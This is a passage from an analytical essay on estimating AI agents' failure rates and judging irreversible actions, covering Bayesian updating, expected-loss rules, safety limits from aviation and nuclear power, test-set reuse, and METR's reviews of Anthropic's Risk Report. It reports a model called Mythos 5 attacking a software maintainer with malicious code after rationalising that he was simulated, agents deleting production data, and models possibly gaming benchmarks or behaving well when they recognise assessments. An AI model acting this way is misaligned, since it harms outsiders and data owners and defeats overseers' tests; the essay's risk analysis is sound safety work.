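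Errors in an estimate near 50% could move the risk either way, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so errors can only make a noticeable difference upwards. Although any argument might be flawed, Ord and colleagues answer that more work can still help, because independent arguments shrink the doubt. For example, the LHC's safety case argued that black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would have let dense stars capture similar ones made by cosmic rays. If both claims were wrong, the survival of those stars would still limit how fast a black hole could grow. If two safety arguments for an agent each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. Using two arguments based on the same simulator would reduce the doubt much less.

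The reasoning doesn't prohibit everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no known way for a falling pencil to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. They don't cancel for an agent with permission to delete a registry, because the permission gives it a clear way to cause the harm, which revoking the permission would remove. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the worry about tiny probabilities is irrelevant to AI in general, because the claimed risks are far from tiny.

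Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. In their example, doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate raises it from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original figure should stand, the weighted average of the two figures is about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the original.

A more serious weakness is that the answer depends on a number nobody knows, the risk if the simulation is faulty. With a 1% chance of a fault and a reported risk of one in a billion, the result could be almost anything:

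| Risk if the simulation is faulty | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The one in 100,000 is therefore an illustration, not a measurement. Still, to rely on the report's figure, the second term must be no larger than one in a billion, which means the risk with a faulty simulation must be at most one in ten million. Someone would need good reasons, unrelated to the simulation, to think the agent was already that safe, and they would then have had little need for the simulation.

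Very small probabilities can be trustworthy. Ord and colleagues give the example of lotteries, which nobody could run without correctly predicting chances below one in a million. People can inspect a lottery's simple mechanism, and many draws would reveal a biased machine. The probability of a single token at a known decision point is nearly as trustworthy. The probability that a country keeps its land registry is less so, because it also depends on a simulator, a judge and someone's guess about situations that haven't happened yet.

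## Using an estimated rate to judge an action

A failure rate is a property of a policy, but people usually have to judge a single action. A company that has lost its data wants to know what the loss shows about the agent. A government may want to know whether to give an agent access to its land registry next week.

### What one failure shows

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data the first time the customer uses it. The customer had considered two possibilities, a careless agent that fails once in 100 uses and a careful one that fails once in a million. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

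$$\frac{P(\text{careless}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{failure})}=\frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})}\times\frac{0.01}{0.000001}.$$

The last fraction is 10,000, so the failure multiplies the odds that the agent is careless by 10,000. The odds the customer should now assign also depend on the odds they assigned before the failure.

| Chance of a careless agent before the first use | After a failure | After a clean first use |
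|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 0.099% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.0001% |

The factor of 10,000 applies only to a failure on first use. If the agent first fails on its 1,000th use, a careful agent is 2.3 times as likely as a careless one to produce that record, because a careless one would almost certainly have failed earlier. An agent that fails once in 1,000 uses would be hundreds of times more likely than either to produce it.

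The strength of the evidence also depends on how people learned of the failure. If a million customers try the same agent and a newspaper reports that one of them lost everything, the careful agent had a 63% chance of producing such a story and the careless one was certain to. The story is therefore only 1.6 times as likely if the agent is careless. People heard about the PocketOS deletion this way, so it is much weaker evidence of carelessness than a deletion in a planned test.

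AISI planned its tests, and the number of runs is known. Nine of the 43 runs included unsanctioned actions. If the runs were independent, that result is more than 300 million times as likely at a rate of 20% as at a rate of 1%. But the most serious attack, on the software maintainer, happened in a single run, so investigators needed replays to interpret it.

### A disposition or a fluke

An action was a fluke if the model rarely takes it from the same decision point, and it reflects a disposition if the model usually does. Mythos 5's attack seems to reflect a disposition. The model continued in all 25 replays with every clarification in place. If it continued only 10% of the time, the chance of that would be one in $10^{25}$. It also attacked in most of Anthropic's early replays and in most rollouts of AISI's other scenarios. The permitted approaches had failed in all of these situations,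 so the evidence only supports a disposition to attack outsiders when stuck, not in general.

The storage agent from the second section very rarely concludes that the production volume is a copy, so reaching that conclusion was a fluke. Once it has reached it, though, it usually deletes the volume, so the deletion was not a fluke.

A rate doesn't explain the disposition. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for an explanation by asking models whether the maintainer was real, and they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated, which would have excused the attack. The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because its training had rewarded completing tasks.

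The one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments were always likely to favor the claim that they weren't. Mythos 5 also gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because a lack of ability can't explain it.

A high rate doesn't make an action wrong. If a customer has asked an agent to delete an obsolete volume, the agent should delete it in every replay. Whether an action was acceptable depends on what the agent knew and was allowed to do. The rate shows how often to expect the same action when the agent faces the same decision again.

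### When a reckless policy gets lucky

Mythos 5's attack failed because the maintainer refused its malicious code, so the model deserves no credit for the failure. An agent that deletes production data in 30% of runs leaves it alone in the other 70%, so one harmless run favours an agent that never deletes it over this reckless one by only 1.4 to 1. Ten harmless runs in a row would be better evidence, because the reckless agent has only a 3% chance of producing them.

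Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. It is harmful when an action can't be undone, because an operator who mistakes luck for reliability will keep running the agent and may discover the mistake only after the data is lost.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad, because sensible risks sometimes go wrong. But if someone accepted a risk they had estimated at one in a billion and the disaster happened, an error in the estimate is a much more likely explanation than bad luck, as the last section showed.

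### Expected loss and benefit

For actions not yet taken, Yang and colleagues argue that only a quantitative estimate can show whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The simplest rule is to compare the expected loss with the benefit. If the action brings in $B$, a failure costs $L$ and the failure rate is $p$, the action is worth taking when

$$pL<B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{B}{L}.$$

With a benefit of 10,000 dollars and a loss of a billion, the rate must be below one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 independent runs with no failures. At a dollar per run, the test would cost 30 times as much as the action brings in, so the test makes sense only if the agent will face the same decision many times.

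An evaluator who wants 95% confidence needs the 300,000 runs. But the expected loss depends on the average of the rates the evaluator considers possible, weighted by how plausible each one is, not on an upper bound. If the evaluator began by treating every rate as equally plausible, that average is about $1/n$ after $n$ clean runs, so 100,000 runs would be enough. However, the doubt about the simulator in the last section's example already uses up the whole allowance of one in 100,000.

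The benefit should be the action's advantage over the next best option. If the agent could archive the volume for a month for an extra 20 dollars, deleting it at once saves only 20 dollars. The tolerable rate then falls from one in 100,000 to one in 50 million, and archiving is almost certainly the better choice.

The loss should include what other people lose. A company worth 50 million dollars can't pay a billion in damages. The most it can lose is 50 million, so it would accept a failure rate of one in 5,000, which is 20 times the rate it would accept if it had to bear the whole loss.

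### When nobody can recover the loss

Expected value is a good guide for someone who makes many similar decisions and can absorb the losses, because the results average out, but not for someone whom a single loss would ruin. For example, suppose a bet doubles your wealth with a probability of 60% and otherwise takes all of it. Each round raises your expected wealth by 20%, so you would keep playing if you wanted to maximise expected money. After 20 rounds your expected wealth is 38 times what you started with, but there is only one chance in 27,000 that you have anything left.

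Defenders of expected value can reply that the example understates the loss. Losing your last dollar is worse than losing one of a million, and ruin also rules out everything you could have done later. If $L$ includes all this, the rule forbids the bet without special treatment of irreversible losses. I think this reply works in theory, but someone has to put a figure on the loss of a country's land registry, or of a civilisation, and the verdict then depends almost entirely on that figure.

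Fixed limits avoid this difficulty because an evaluator who applies one has to estimate only the failure rate, and a developer can't justify a higher risk by promising a larger benefit. Limits also protect people who bear a risk without sharing in the gains. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it isn't worth a "whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation to get the benefits of AI sooner. But because a limit doesn't account for benefits, even real ones, it can forbid an action that would have saved more than it endangered.

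### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical limits for decades. The last column lists how many failure-free trials it would take to show with 95% confidence that an agent meets each limit, if the limit applied to each of its decisions.

| Event | Limit or target | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core (US) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 |
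| Large early release of radioactivity (US) | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | 300,000 |
| Catastrophic failure of one kind in a large airliner (US and Europe) | about 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion |

The airliner figure is based on past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so the limit for each is one in a billion per flight hour.

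In addition to that number, regulators require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. For software, they prescribe how developers must write and check it instead of asking for a failure rate. An agent that can delete both the data and the backups with one command would violate the single-failure requirement at any value of $p$.

British safety regulators combine limits with costs and benefits. If an industrial activity exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, they normally treat the risk as unacceptable. They normally treat a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

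Any such limit needs a unit, because a limit of one failure per million decisions allows far more failures from an agent that decides often than from one that decides rarely.

### How a test set wears out

To show that an agent meets a limit on its failure rate, a developer needs to test it on situations that had no influence on it. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of situations. A test of 1,000 situations finds about ten failures, and the developer trains the agent until it handles those ten correctly. The training may have taught it a general lesson and cut its failure rate to one in 10,000, or it may have taught it to handle only those ten situations and left the rate elsewhere at 1%. The same test would now show no failures in either case, so the rule of three no longer applies to it.

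A fresh sample of 1,000 situations would distinguish the two cases, because it should contain about ten failures in the second case and probably none in the first. But if the developer trains on those failures too, the next test needs another fresh sample.

Reusing a test set to choose between versions of an agent can make its results misleading, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 0.3%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 situations without a failure, and the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 64%. If the developer releases a version because it passed, that version was only lucky and still has a failure rate of 0.3%.

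New situations from the same scenario generator may not be an adequate test, because a model trained on failures from that generator could learn to recognise its style and behave well only there. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks they report.

### How reviewers weigh such evidence

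As of December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have published a tolerated failure rate for irreversible actions by its agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. Its separate claim about irreversible threats from Anthropic's own use of its models is that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August document rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February.

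Unless phrases like "very unlikely" come with numbers, nobody can tell whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. They are also hard to combine. The report calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a resulting catastrophe. A reader who takes these to mean 5% and 60% gets a 2% chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain, while one who takes them to mean 0.5% and 80% gets 0.1%. Cotra considers companies' claims about such risks too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence.

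A limit also has little force if nobody has to act when a model exceeds it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

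In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

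By Bayes' rule, a pass is stronger evidence of alignment when the assessment catches more misaligned models. Suppose a reviewer gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. If the assessment catches 95% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it catches half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if misaligned models always recognise the assessment and behave well, it stays at 10%. In March, METR (2026) had disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on the assessment's ability to detect misalignment, which METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened.

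An argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its dispositions. But the argument has to be made again for each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

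Readers can't fully check that judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

The argument from limited capabilities also applies only to catastrophes that the models are unable to cause. Deleting a company's database takes one command, and agents have been able to do that for years. The case for safety then has to rest on the agent's failure rate and on whether anyone can restore the data.
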